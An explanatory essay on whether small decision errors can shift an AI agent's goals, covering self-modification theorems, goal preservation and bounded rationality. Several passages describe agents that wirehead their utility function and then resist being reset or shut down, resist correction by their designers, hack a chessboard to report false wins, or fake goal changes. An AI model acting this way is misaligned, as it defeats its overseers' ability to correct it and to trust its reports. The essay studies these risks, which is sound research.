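# Whether Small Decision Errors Can Gradually Shift an Agent's Goals

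## What would it mean for an agent's mistakes to shift its goals?

Goal drift is a gradual, unintended change in what an agent pursues. In artificial intelligence, an "agent" is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them to bring about a goal, such as a chess program, a warehouse robot, or a language model that books flights. Every real agent has limited knowledge, time and computing power, so it will sometimes decide wrongly. Economists call decision-making under these limits bounded rationality. People disagree about whether such errors, when small, could slowly change an artificial agent's ultimate goals. The question matters in practice because people now leave software agents to work unsupervised for long stretches, and some agents can alter the code or instructions that govern their own later behaviour.

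Part of the dispute arises because people use the phrase "its goals have shifted" for several different events. A small example helps to distinguish them.

### A program that runs a greenhouse

Suppose a program manages a greenhouse. Each morning it reads its sensors and decides whether to water. Its *belief* is a rule that assigns probabilities to the next sensor readings, based on its past actions and observations and the action it is considering. Its *policy* is the rule it uses to choose an action based on that same history. Its *utility function* gives each possible course of events a number. Here each day scores between 0 and 1, depending on the share of plants that are healthy that evening. The program "wants" healthy plants only in the sense that its utility function scores them higher. Healthy plants are its top-level goal, which it pursues as an end in itself. Moist soil is a subgoal,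 worth having only because plants need it.

These definitions follow *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016), a formal study of agents that can rewrite themselves.

This morning the program puts the chance of a hot day at 60%. Dry plants suffer badly in heat, and wet roots do some harm on a cool day:

| | Hot day (60%) | Cool day (40%) | Expected utility |
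|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.78 |
| Do not water | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.58 |

The last column is the average of the possible results, each weighted by its probability. For watering, that is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.78. A rational agent in the standard sense takes the action with the highest expected utility, so the program waters.

Today's watering also affects next month's plants, so the program has to add up utility over many days. It multiplies each day's utility by a discount factor, γ, once for every day that day lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, tomorrow counts for 0.9 of today, the day after for 0.81, and a day a month away for about 0.04. Perfect health forever then adds up to 1/(1 − γ) = 10, the highest total the program could achieve.

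### Wrong about the means, or after something else

Suppose the thermometer reads too high, and the true chance of a hot day is 30%. Watering is then worth 0.69 and leaving the plants alone 0.79. The program waters anyway and gives up 0.10. This is a mistake about means. The program's goal is still healthy plants, and it will stop making the mistake if someone repairs the thermometer. A program with a perfect thermometer could make the same mistake if it ran out of computing time and guessed.

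If the program's goals had changed, it would keep soaking the beds even after someone repaired the thermometer and the forecast became accurate, because its utility function now rewarded wet soil.

The philosopher David Hume drew this distinction in the eighteenth century, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*. He wrote that he may want to do something as a means to some good, but once he learns that it does not produce that good, the action "must become indifferent" to him, though he still wants the good itself. We can therefore test an agent by correcting its picture of the world and seeing what it keeps doing. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) contains a modern version of this idea, for agents that plan with a model of the world and a separate model of what is worth having. Improving the world model tends to cure incompetence, but if the model of what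 is worth having is biased, the same improvement can make matters worse because the agent plans more skilfully towards the wrong thing. For example, a better weather forecast would help the program with the bad thermometer, but it would also help the program whose goal is wet soil to flood the beds more efficiently.

*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes a single trained agent that showed both kinds of failure. The agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner through a simulated landscape. When the experimenters flipped its view upside down, it got stuck near the edge of the map. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent still steered around obstacles as skilfully as before, but it followed the new partner from one penalty to the next, even though it could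 observe the penalties, as if its goal were to follow the partner.

Their tree-chopping agent is a less clear case, and closer to the greenhouse. It earned reward for felling trees, which grew back faster when more were left standing. As it got better at chopping, it stripped most of its simulated plots bare, earned almost nothing for a long time, and then learned to chop sparingly. Shah and colleagues count the stripping as pursuit of an unintended goal, "chop as fast as possible". It could as easily be a mistake about means, since the reward never changed and experience eventually altered the behaviour. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) makes the general point that failures of goal and of capability are often hard to tell apart in practice. Its example is an image classifier that learned to treat a ruler in the photograph as a sign of a malignant tumour. The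 classifier may have had the wrong goal, or it may just have been bad at finding cancer.

Behaviour alone cannot show whether such cases are mistakes or new goals. Everitt and colleagues show that any policy is optimal for a utility function that assigns 1 when the latest action agrees with that policy and 0 when it does not. By this construction, a program that drowns its plants because of a bad thermometer perfectly pursues the goal "act exactly like this". Telling a mistake from a new goal therefore requires further evidence, such as Hume's test or a look at the code.

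The pattern of an agent's errors is partial evidence of whether its goals have shifted. The AI company Anthropic divided the errors of reasoning models from summer 2025 into bias (consistently wrong) and variance (wrong in a different way each time), and found that variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned. Errors that vary in this way do not look like the pursuit of a new goal. Consistent errors might be, but they can also occur without any goal, as when a faulty thermometer always reads too high.

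The distinction between means and ends can break down when an agent's means include changes to itself, and the whole question of drift depends on such cases. The greenhouse program might rewrite its own code to run faster, or build a successor, a later version that carries on its work. Choosing a successor is a decision about means, and the program can get it wrong like any other. If the successor has a different utility function, though, a mistake about means has changed the ends. Hume's correction no longer works, because the successor can learn every relevant fact about the greenhouse and find nothing to regret. In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) see "no deep difference" between building a successor that shares one's goals and keeping one's own goals the same over time. They describe a related hazard in subgoals. An agent that builds houses may hand the stairs to a sub-program,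 which should care about stairs only as parts of houses. Similarly, the greenhouse program might create a watering routine that cares about moisture even when it doesn't help the plants.

### Three things that "the goal has shifted" can mean

**The stored goal has changed.** The file that holds the utility function now has different contents. For example, the greenhouse program, short of computing time, might have replaced its check of plant health with a count of green pixels in the camera image. Even an edit that looks minor can change what an agent chooses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* has an example about carrying an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With utilities of 10 for walking dry and unburdened, 5 for dry but burdened and 0 for wet, taking the umbrella has the higher expected utility, 5 to 4. With utilities of 8, 4 and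 2, the order of preference is the same, but leaving the umbrella at home is better, 4.4 to 4.

**The behaviour now serves the original goal worse, whatever goal is stored.** Here the file reads as it did on the first day, but after two hundred revisions of the watering rules half the plants are dead. The natural measure is value loss, which is how much less the agent can expect to achieve than the best possible agent, judged by the original goal. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, use a measure of this kind. They compare the value attainable from some future moment onward with the value that the agent, after all its revisions, will actually attain. Experiments on language models also judge drift by behaviour. Arike, Donoway and colleagues, in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, define drift as an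 agent's tendency to deviate from its original objective over time. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes a test in which the experimenters replace a profit goal with an environmental one partway through, and count the model as having switched if its actions over the last ten steps depart far enough from profit-seeking.

**The words of the goal now have a different meaning.** The file is unchanged and the program is as skilful as ever, but its picture of the world has changed. Suppose the utility function counts healthy plants, and the program then learns that the strawberries in bed four are joined by runners, so they could be counted as forty plants or as one. De Blanc (2011) named this problem in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*. In one of his examples, an agent must hold a region of space at a set temperature, which it understands as the movement of atoms. It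 then adopts quantum physics, where atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, so its goal is no longer well defined. De Blanc proposed translating the old utility function into the new model by finding the closest match between the two models. He ran a small test with an agent whose goal was to stand at the right-hand end of a four-square corridor. When the agent discovered that the corridor had five squares, the translation sent it to the new right-hand end, as one would hope.

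It is debatable how often a better world model would upset a goal in this way. *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2014) raises the possibility that an AI could discover that almost any goal we give it is undefined, including "maximize the meaningfulness of human life." Demski and Garrabrant are less worried about changes at the level of physics, because people value things like tables and friends, which belong to a high-level picture of the world, and keep those values when their understanding of physics changes. A new interpretation of a goal can also be an improvement, which makes this kind of shift hard to classify. People who test military AI face the same difficulty. According to *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026), testers have no general criterion for goal drift, and it remains an open problem to distinguish a sensible change of priorities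 after new intelligence from the pursuit of a misread order.

People arguing about drift often prove one of these things and conclude another. Tětek and colleagues prove a result about value loss in a model where the policy changes and the utility function stays fixed. They call the result "gradual misalignment" and are open about using lost value as a proxy for it, but the proof does not show that the stored goal changes. People make the same mistake in the reassuring direction when they infer that an agent will go on serving its goal well because it judges its future by its present utility function and so has a reason to keep that function. The agent could keep the file intact and still kill the plants. Experiments that score behaviour have a similar weakness, because a model that stops seeking profit may have adopted another goal or may have lost track of its task.

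### How an error can stay small and still matter

Most small errors are harmless in the long run. If the greenhouse program loses 0.01 a day through imprecise watering, it loses 3.65 in a year, out of a possible 365. The total loss grows, but the program performs as well on the last day as on the first, and its goals have not drifted. It has a bounded decision error, one that never exceeds a fixed size.

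Small changes to an agent's goals can add up when each decision sets the standard for the next. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes* (2012), someone offers Gandhi a million dollars to take a pill that makes him 1% less reluctant to kill. He accepts, because he could give the money to charity and would still be a pacifist at 99% of his original reluctance. On reflection, he would stop at five pills. But the Gandhi who decides about the sixth is at 95%, so he minds killing a little less and would be comfortable going down to 90%. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* (2018) applies the story to an AI that loosens one of its own constraints to perform better, by at most 5% at a time. If it loosens the constraint by the full 5% each time, the constraint is at 95% of its original strength after one revision, 90.25% after two, and less than half after fourteen. Every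 revision stays within the limit because each is measured against the previous version rather than the original.

Discounting can also make large losses look small. With γ = 0.9, suppose the program makes a choice this morning that will permanently kill every plant in sixty days. Measured today, the loss is 10 × 0.9⁶⁰, or about 0.018, compared with 0.10 for the single needless watering. So a program that never falls short by more than 0.02, as measured on the day of each decision, could still lose the entire greenhouse within about two months. This is a failure if a programmer added the discount to keep the calculation manageable, but not if the owner really cares that little about the spring. Tětek and colleagues base their theorem on this gap between the calculated loss and the owner's actual loss, and conclude that drift is possible "even if the error is bounded at every step".

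### The two answers

One answer is that drift comes with any fallible reasoning. *value drift threat models*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, describes a mechanism that supports this answer. It says that agents with limited powers are bad at considering all their values when they make a decision, and are virtually certain to leave something out when a single decision settles a great deal. People will do this when they build the first AI of general human ability, that AI will do it when it builds its successor, and so on. The post treats this as a problem for designers, who need to build an AI that keeps its values intact when it improves itself. The claim that drift is inherent goes further, since it means that no design could fully achieve this.

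The other answer is that drift comes from particular designs. A commenter on the 2018 post about loosened constraints argued that almost any AI would be "100% on board with avoiding value drift", which would leave its builders less to solve in advance. The commenter made an exception for a system that starts out well below human intelligence and improves by rewriting itself, but thought the solution even there was to let the system revise its model of the world and give it no incentive to change its utility function. Another commenter doubted that a fully general AI could be so stable, and added that some changes in values might be correct, as when an agent adjusts one value to fit with the rest.

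The claim that drift is inherent has to hold for every agent that makes mistakes, however it is designed, so one such agent whose errors never change its goals would refute it. Anyone who attributes drift to design therefore has to describe an agent like that and specify which of the three kinds of shift it is safe from.

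## Why would a perfectly rational agent keep its goals?

A rational agent uses its current goals to compare the futures its actions would lead to. In the simplest version of the Gandhi story, someone offers Gandhi a single pill that would make him want to kill people. He predicts that he would kill if he took it, and he doesn't want people to die, so he refuses. He might be happy with his new desires after taking the pill, but that doesn't affect his decision because he is still a pacifist when he makes it.

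Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, made the same argument about machines. The paper lists several "drives", which are tendencies that advanced AI systems of any design will have unless someone explicitly counteracts them. One is to protect the utility function from modification. In *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a conference talk about the paper, Omohundro explained that a change a system makes to itself affects everything it does from then on. This gives the system a strong reason to look for improvements such as faster algorithms, but it also means that the results of an edit that subtly alters its goals could be bad throughout, judged by the goals it has now. For example, an agent that loves books might pick up the goal of burning them from a malicious arsonist. Omohundro therefore expected such systems to study themselves closely before changing anything, and to spell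 out their present goals so that later versions would keep serving them.

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, called an agent's tendency to preserve its goals "goal-content integrity". An agent is more likely to achieve its present top-level goals if it still has them in the future, so it has a reason now to prevent changes to them. The argument doesn't apply to subgoals, which an intelligent agent will revise all the time as it learns. Bostrom considers keeping one's goals more fundamental, in a sense, than staying alive. For example, the plants in a greenhouse would be as well off as before if someone deleted the program tending them and ran an exact copy on another computer, but worse off if the program survived and its goal changed to keeping the soil wet.

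Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* examines how strong this reason is if we know nothing about what the agent wants. It considers an imaginary superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are random. In one simple case, Sia can keep her desires and then choose between two prizes, a and b, or change her desires in a way that will make her choose a. She may also care about whether her desires change. Changing them is best only if she prefers "change and get a" to both "keep and get a" and "keep and get b". If the appeal of each outcome is an independent draw from the same distribution, that happens one time in three, so she keeps her desires two times in three. Gallow concludes that there is a bias towards keeping one's desires in many decisions, though not in all.

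### Agents that choose their own next policy

Everitt and colleagues formalized Omohundro's argument mathematically and found that it fails for two kinds of agent that a programmer could easily build by accident.

In the ordinary model of an agent, actions affect only the world, but in the self-modification model every action has two parts, written aₜ = (ǎₜ, πₜ₊₁). The first part is what the agent does in the world at time t, such as opening a valve. The second part selects the policy that will choose the agent's next action. An agent that always selects its present policy never modifies itself. In another version of the model, the second part is a utility function, uₜ₊₁, and the agent's next policy is the best one according to that function.

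The agent starts with a policy π₁, which chooses only the first action and the next policy, π₂. Then π₂ chooses the second action and π₃, and so on. If the agent ever selects a bad policy, that policy will choose both the next action and the policy that replaces it.

The agent in this model can make essentially any edit at any time, which is a deliberate exaggeration of its powers. If such an agent leaves its goals alone, one with less freedom will have even fewer chances to damage them. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification here, because a policy already specifies what to do after every possible history. For example, a program that waters less after a run of cool days is still following the same policy.

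The model's utility functions score only what happens in the world, so they don't penalise edits themselves. Everitt and colleagues see this as an advantage. Some edits are useful, such as one that makes the program faster without changing its behaviour, and it would be hard to write a penalty that allowed these and blocked the rest.

### Three ways to value an edit

Suppose the greenhouse program discovers a command that would replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. If it ignores the command, it expects the plants to score 0.8 a day. If it runs the command, it will still water properly today, but from tomorrow it will have no reason to look after the plants, and they will score 0.3 a day. The discount factor is 0.9, as before.

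Everitt and colleagues define three agents that would value this edit differently. In the table, Q is the value of an action and E is an average over what the agent may observe next. V(π) is the value of the future if the agent's current policy keeps choosing the actions, and V(πₜ₊₁) is its value if the newly selected policy chooses them.

| Agent | How it values an action | Ignore the command | Run the command |
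|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | Q = E[uₜ₊₁ + γV(π)] | 8 | 10 |
| Ignorant | Q = E[uₜ + γV(π)] | 8 | 8 |
| Realistic | Q = E[uₜ + γV(πₜ₊₁)] | 8 | 3.5 |

The hedonistic agent scores each moment with the utility function it will have at that moment. After the edit, every day scores 1 even if the plants are dead, so the total is 10.

The ignorant agent evaluates the future with its current utility function, but it predicts that it will keep following its current policy however it modifies itself. It expects healthy plants either way, so it values both choices at 8.

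The realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but it correctly predicts which policy will control its future actions. It expects 0.8 today and 0.3 every day after that, for a discounted total of 0.8 + 0.9 × 3 = 3.5, so it ignores the command.

Theorem 14 generalises the hedonistic case. Let π′ be a policy that adopts the always-1 utility function at every step and takes any actions in the world. Then Vʰᵉ(π, h) ≤ Vʰᵉ(π′, h) for every policy π and every history h, where "he" stands for hedonistic. This holds because π′ collects 1 at every step, which adds up to 1/(1 − γ), and no policy can collect more.

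Everitt and colleagues illustrate the theorem with an agent that plays chess through a text interface and is rewarded for making legal moves and winning. The designer hopes it will look for good moves, but the agent finds a bug that lets it set its utility function to 1 by typing a command in place of a move. A hedonistic agent types the command and then only has to make sure that nobody changes the function back. In the worst case, its only goal is to survive in this state, and it could be hard to stop. In a milder case, it is indifferent to being switched off.

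Theorem 15 shows that an ignorant agent is indifferent to how it modifies itself. If two policies, π and π̃, differ only in the edit they make after one particular history h, then Vⁱᵍ(π̃, h) = Vⁱᵍ(π, h). The agent assigns the same value to a harmless edit and a ruinous one, so it could ruin itself while always making the best choice by its own calculation. It could do this through physical damage as well as by editing its code. In one of the paper's examples, a Mars rover changes its future policy by running into a rock and damaging its own computer.

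### Why the realistic agent stays on course

Theorem 16 is the formal version of Omohundro's claim. It applies to a realistic agent whose first policy, π₁, is optimal, and it states that at every later time t

Q₁ʳᵉ(h, πₜ(h)) = Q₁ʳᵉ(h, π₁(h)).

Here h is the history so far, and Q₁ʳᵉ is the realistic value of an action, judged by the original utility function u₁. The action the agent chooses at time t is as good for the original goal as the one the original policy would have chosen, whatever policy the agent has adopted by then. The realistic chess player doesn't type the command, because its future self would then have no reason to win and would play worse.

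The proof is by induction. The first policy, π₁, is optimal by assumption, so it remains to show that an optimal policy always selects another optimal policy. Suppose that today's policy is optimal and that one possible successor is flawed. After some observation that the agent could make tomorrow, the successor would choose a worse action than π₁ would, and after every other observation it would do no better than π₁. The agent gives every possible observation a probability above zero, so the flaw lowers the successor's average value, and selecting π₁ would be strictly better. An optimal policy never chooses an action when a strictly better one is available, so today's policy does not select the flawed successor. Tomorrow's policy is therefore optimal too, and the same reasoning applies the day after.

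Suppose new watering rules for the greenhouse work as well as the old ones on hot days but would do 0.5 worth of harm if tomorrow is cool. If the chance of a cool day is 40%, adopting the rules lowers expected value by 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.18. If the flaw appeared only in a hailstorm, with a chance of one in a thousand, the loss would be 0.00045. A perfect optimizer would still reject the rules, but an agent that can overlook a difference that small might adopt them and then use them to choose its next edit.

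Everitt and colleagues admit that the good performance of realistic agents is "nearly tautological", since the realistic value function is the expected utility of the original goal. Theorem 16 does improve on a 2012 result by Bill Hibbard, who proved that at least one optimal policy leaves itself unmodified. Hibbard's result holds even for ignorant agents, and it doesn't rule out another optimal policy that makes a harmful edit. Theorem 16 rules this out for realistic agents, however they break ties between equally good actions.

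The theorem's guarantee is about value loss, so it allows the stored goal to change. A realistic agent may replace its utility function as long as the new one leads to actions that are equally good by the standard of the old one. The theorem also avoids the problem of a goal whose words change their meaning, because the model's utility functions score sequences of actions and observations, which stay the same when the agent adopts a new theory of physics.

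The agent doesn't need accurate beliefs about the world either. The theorem requires the agent to choose optimally given its beliefs, and the result holds for every sequence of observations, however surprising. Ordinary factual errors, such as those caused by the bad thermometer, are therefore not enough to cause drift in this model. Errors about the effects of self-modification are more dangerous, as the ignorant agent shows. Everitt and colleagues assume that the agent knows exactly what each of its edits will do, and they call relaxing this assumption an important next step.

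The guarantee also applies only to histories that the agent reaches. Suppose the program never opens the roof vents in January. It could adopt a policy that responds disastrously to open vents in January, because it expects to lose nothing from a rule it will never use. That expectation is correct for a perfect optimizer, but an agent that opened the vents by mistake would have to follow the disastrous rule.

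This stability makes a realistic agent resist correction if its designers gave it the wrong goal. If they wanted it to learn its utility function gradually, it may prefer to stop learning and keep the function it has. It may also remove any exploration they built in, since trying unfamiliar actions usually lowers expected utility in the short run. And the theorem doesn't prevent the agent from tampering with its observations. The realistic chess player will leave its utility function alone, but it might still hack the chessboard program to report wins that never happened.

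### Is it irrational to give up a goal?

In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality, which they understand as taking the necessary means to one's goals, does not require an agent to keep its goals. They accept that keeping a goal usually makes an agent more likely to achieve it, but they deny that an agent which drops the goal has made a mistake.

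Suppose the greenhouse program waters the plants on Monday, deletes its goal that night, and lets the plants dry out on Tuesday. According to Southan and colleagues, the program is never irrational, because it never fails at a goal it still has. On Monday it does everything the goal requires of it that day, and by Tuesday it no longer has a goal that calls for watering the plants.

The natural reply is that the program was irrational on Monday night, because it still wanted the plants to be healthy on Tuesday and keeping the goal was a necessary means to that, just like keeping the water connected. Southan and colleagues respond that a goal is unlike other means. The program will fail on Tuesday at something it is still trying to do if it disconnects its water, but not if it deletes the goal. Critics are unconvinced because they think that irrationality consists in refusing a necessary means,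 and that the program did this on Monday night whether or not anything later counts as a failure.

The disagreement is about what it means to have a goal. On Monday night, the program's utility function ranks a future in which the plants dry out on Tuesday below one in which they don't, regardless of what the program will want by then. Deleting the goal is therefore a mistake for any agent that maximizes expected utility over more than the next moment. Other goals matter only while the agent has them. For example, someone who means to finish a crossword is no worse off if they lose interest in it. An agent whose goals were all like this would have no reason to protect them. Unlike the hedonistic agent, it would have no positive reason to change them either, but they could drift without any error on its part.

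So the critics are right about agents with utility functions. But Omohundro meant the argument to cover advanced systems of any design, and the timing problem shows that the argument needs an assumption about how the system values the future. Theorems 14 and 15 support this conclusion.

### Why have a fixed goal at all?

A sceptic can accept that an agent with a fixed goal would protect it and still ask why an AI would have a fixed goal. People don't seem to have one. They use the same general skills to plan a holiday, a career or a war, and their deepest goals change over the years, often with their approval. Bostrom gives the example of someone who decides to have a child. They may not particularly like children now, but they expect to value their own child for its own sake. Humans also became far more capable than other apes without any obvious sign that their goals had become more fixed.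 An AI might likewise have general skills and no permanent goal, in which case people might be able to change its mind about what to pursue.

One answer is that a capable agent with unstable goals will tend to make them stable. Suppose a greenhouse program's goal switches between growing plants on weekdays and saving water at weekends. Every Monday it fills the tanks, and every Saturday it shuts off the supply and undoes the week's work. Each version of the program would do better by its own standard if it could disable the other, and both might do better if they merged into one program with a compromise goal. Both versions therefore have a reason to end the switching, even though they favor different goals.

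This is a good reason to expect that goals will eventually settle, at least in agents that can foresee the conflict and edit themselves, but it gives little reason to expect the original goals to survive. If the weekday program loses, the agent ends up with a stable goal of saving water. If the two programs merge, the agent ends up with a goal that neither program started with.

Omohundro also argues that agents will come to have consistent preferences. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever, spending time and energy without ending up better off. Competitors can profit from such inconsistencies, so competition tends to remove them. Omohundro expects a system that can inspect its own design to also remove inconsistencies that nobody has exploited yet, until it behaves as though it were maximizing expected utility.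 Bostrom is more cautious about a similar argument concerning inconsistent beliefs, which a clever bookmaker can exploit with a series of bets. An agent that never expects to meet such a bookmaker, or that refuses to bet, has little to lose from some inconsistency and may save effort by tolerating it.

An agent might also have many values, with different ones active in different situations. When it meets a new kind of problem, its existing values may give it no guidance, and it may serve them best by adopting a new one. People do something similar in moral philosophy when they try out a principle, look for cases where it conflicts with what they already believe, and then restrict or reject it. Such an agent's existing values would limit how far its goals could move but wouldn't keep them fixed.

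### When changing a goal helps to achieve it

Even an agent with a fixed goal can sometimes achieve more of it by adopting a different one. Bostrom lists four kinds of case:

- **Goals about goals.** An agent may want to become the kind of agent that is motivated by compassion. Omohundro has a stranger example, a utility function that rewards only the time during which the stored utility function has the value zero.
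- **Storage costs.** If part of a utility function takes up a lot of memory and will almost certainly never matter, the agent may delete it.
- **Other people's preferences.** Others may care what the agent's goals are, and it may have a reason to please them or to frustrate them.
- **Signalling.** A partner may refuse a deal until the agent adopts keeping its word as a top-level goal and lets the partner verify this. Omohundro, crediting Carl Shulman, describes a hostile version, in which an agent visibly acquires a taste for costly revenge so that nobody dares to attack it.

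These cases are compatible with Theorem 16 because they break its assumptions. In the model, utility functions can't refer to the agent's edits to itself, and using memory has no downside. The model also assumes that the agent's observations never depend on how it has edited itself, which is false when other people can read its code and react to it.

The model of Everitt and colleagues also assumes that an agent can combine any action in the world with any edit to itself. Gallow gives an example in which this assumption fails. Sia wants only to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button makes her want only to press the right one, and pressing the right button makes her want only to press the left one. If she insists on keeping her present goal, she can never press the left button. She does better to press it, accept the new goal, and then press the right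 button, which gives her back her old goal. If the assumption held, she could press the left button and keep her goal.

The most detailed treatment of signalling is *An AGI modifying its utility function in violation of the strong orthogonality thesis*, by the economist James Miller, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020). The strong orthogonality thesis holds that in any environment, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. The paper argues that in some environments a sufficiently intelligent agent would choose to change its goal. It would usually do so only if it cares how others treat it, others can see at least part of its utility function, and it expects the change to leave it better off, judged by its old utility function.

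The last condition can be met when changing the goal is itself the behaviour that serves the old goal better. Otherwise, the agent could adopt the better behaviour and keep its goal. In the paper's example, a villain with a brain scanner will shoot you and destroy everything you value unless your values change. Pretending won't work, so the best plan by your present values is to give them up.

Less dramatic cases come from bargaining. Suppose two agents have to divide $100, and both get nothing if they fail to agree. An agent that has visibly made itself hate any share below $80 will probably get $80, but two such agents will get nothing if they meet. Becoming incapable of lying can also be a mistake. Suppose an AI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If the castle is weak, attackers who know that the AI can't lie will take its silence as a sign of weakness and destroy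 the castle. If they know that it can lie, they learn nothing from what it says and raid the surrounding fields instead. The AI may prefer a guaranteed raid on the fields to an even chance of losing the castle.

The pressure on an AI to change its goal depends on how powerful its competitors are. An AI much more powerful than everyone around it gains nothing by impressing them, so the usual argument for keeping its goal applies. The paper also describes the opposite extreme, a world of evenly matched AIs in which any small disadvantage is fatal. Each AI gains an edge by giving up a little more of its original goal to become a better ally or a more frightening enemy, until almost none of that goal may be left. These thought experiments assume that agents can verify one another's goals, which is hard when an agent has a strong incentive to fake the change.

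One of the paper's cases shows how a series of rational changes could reverse a goal. An AI that wants to make paperclips forms an alliance with one that wants to make thumbtacks. To build trust, each adopts a utility function that gives half its weight to paperclips and half to thumbtacks. Each expects the deal to serve its original goal. They then meet a third AI that loves thumbtacks, hates paperclips, and threatens war unless they adopt its values. Under their mixed goals, the extra thumbtacks they could make in peacetime are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose, so they agree. The first AI now wants to rid the universe of paperclips, even though each of its choices was correct by the goals it had at the time.

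As a precaution, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström suggest that when the AI first changes its goal, it should also make itself unwilling to accept any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. The paperclip maker would then have refused the third AI's demand. Its ally has a different worry, that the paperclip maker's new preference for thumbtacks is worth little if the next change of goal can easily erase it.

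## Which decision errors can a limited agent not avoid?

Under Theorem 16, an agent that always finds the best action by its own standards keeps its goals. The perfectly rational agent of economic theory is even more capable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, it has complete information about its options, perfect foresight of their consequences, and the means to solve a usually very complicated optimization problem. In 1955 the economist Herbert Simon proposed replacing this agent with one of "limited knowledge and ability". Simon had people and firms in mind, but Naudé (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Economics of Decision-Making*, applies the idea to AI systems as well.

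Simon's main alternative to optimizing was satisficing, which means searching until an option meets a preset standard. Suppose the greenhouse program can choose among 10,000 watering schedules and accepts the first one that should keep 80% of the plants healthy. It will usually miss the best schedule. If its programmers raise the standard to 95%, it will find a better schedule but take longer, and the plants need water in the meantime. The programmers can reduce error by accepting more delay, or the reverse, but they can't eliminate both.

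### Deciding how long to think

The statistician I. J. Good defined "type II" rationality as maximizing expected utility after accounting for the effort of deliberation. By this standard, an agent should keep thinking as long as the expected benefit outweighs the effort. Working out whether it does also takes effort, and so does working out how much effort to put into that.

*How to Decide How to Decide How to...* (Lipman, 1991) illustrates the problem with a choice between $100 and a prize that depends on a 500-digit number. The prize is nothing if the number is prime and $200 if it isn't. The agent can see the number, so in principle it has all the information it needs. But it can't tell at a glance which option is better, and each way of finding out raises another question. It could run a test on a computer, but it may not know how long the test would take. It could buy a book of algorithms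 to find a faster test, but it may not know whether the book is worth buying.

Lipman proved that an economist can still build a consistent model of such an agent. The model starts with a list of the agent's possible actions, then adds every procedure for choosing among them, every procedure for choosing among those procedures, and so on. If no single computation can reveal too much, the list eventually stops growing, although this may take more than an ordinary infinite sequence of steps. The finished list includes every way the agent could improve its view of its options, and the agent picks the item that looks best to it. The list exists only in the economist's model, so the agent doesn't have to think through all of it.

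This makes limited rationality consistent, but the agent can still choose wrongly. Lipman accepts that the agent's perception of what is best "may be seriously flawed". The agent in the example may sensibly decide not to test the number and then take the wrong prize.

Philosophers disagree about whether to call such a choice irrational. *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality* (Thorstad, 2022) discusses the view that an action is rational if the deliberation behind it was rational. On this view, a program that had good reason to stop thinking after one second did nothing irrational, even if it then overwatered the plants. This may be the right way to judge the program, but the plants are still overwatered, and a harmful change to the program's own code would do the same damage however sensible the deliberation behind it was.

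### The best program that a machine can run

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, avoid the regress by judging whole programs rather than single decisions. They point out that a chess program could be designed to find the right move eventually and take 10⁵⁰ times too long. A program that calculated the ideal amount of thought for every move would have a similar problem, because that calculation also uses up time on the clock. So they ask which program would do best on a particular machine, with every delay counted:

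l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l that machine M can run.

Here **E** is the set of environments the agent may face, with a probability for each, and V is the expected utility of running the program in those environments. An agent that runs this program is called bounded-optimal.

In one of their examples, a machine must act before a deadline that falls at random within the next ten seconds. It has three decision rules, which take 2, 5 and 7 seconds and give results worth 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7. Running all three in that order is worth 0.25 on average. Running only the 7-second rule is worth 0.21, because the deadline usually arrives before it finishes. No selection or order of the rules does better than 0.25, so a machine that scores 0.25 is bounded-optimal even though it often acts on a poor answer or has no answer.

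Bounded optimality therefore allows errors but requires the designer to choose the program that does best on average despite them. If an agent can rewrite itself, and its machine could also run a program that refuses every rewrite, then the bounded-optimal program must do at least as well on average as that one. It may make some bad rewrites, but their expected harm can't exceed the expected benefit of the good ones.

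This program is hard to find. The computer scientist Sanmay Das argues that it isn't obvious which range of environments the designer should plan for, and that the search for the best program is itself intractable. The chess computer in Russell and Subramanian's example had 8 megabytes of memory, or about 67 million bits, which allows 2 to the power of 67 million different programs. A designer with limited time will have to settle for a program that seems good, so bounded optimality moves the errors from the agent's task to the designer's.

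### Where errors come from

Tětek and colleagues sort errors by the part of the decision that goes wrong. In the greenhouse, the four sources would look like this:

| Source | Example | What would correct it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong beliefs | The thermometer reads too high | Better information about the world |
| Wrong values | The utility function counts green pixels instead of healthy plants | Better information about what the owner wants |
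| Wrong discounting | γ is 0.9, but the owner cares about next spring almost as much as today | A higher γ |
| Incomplete search | The program checks 50 of the 10,000 schedules | More computing time or a better method of search |

Tětek and colleagues measure each source of error differently. A belief has an error of at most ε if the probability it assigns to any event is within ε of the correct one. A utility function has an error of at most ε if the value it assigns to any single moment is within ε of the correct value. For discounting, they compare the agent's γ with the correct one. They describe incomplete search by its result, calling the agent an ε-optimizer if its chosen action falls short of the best available one by at most ε.

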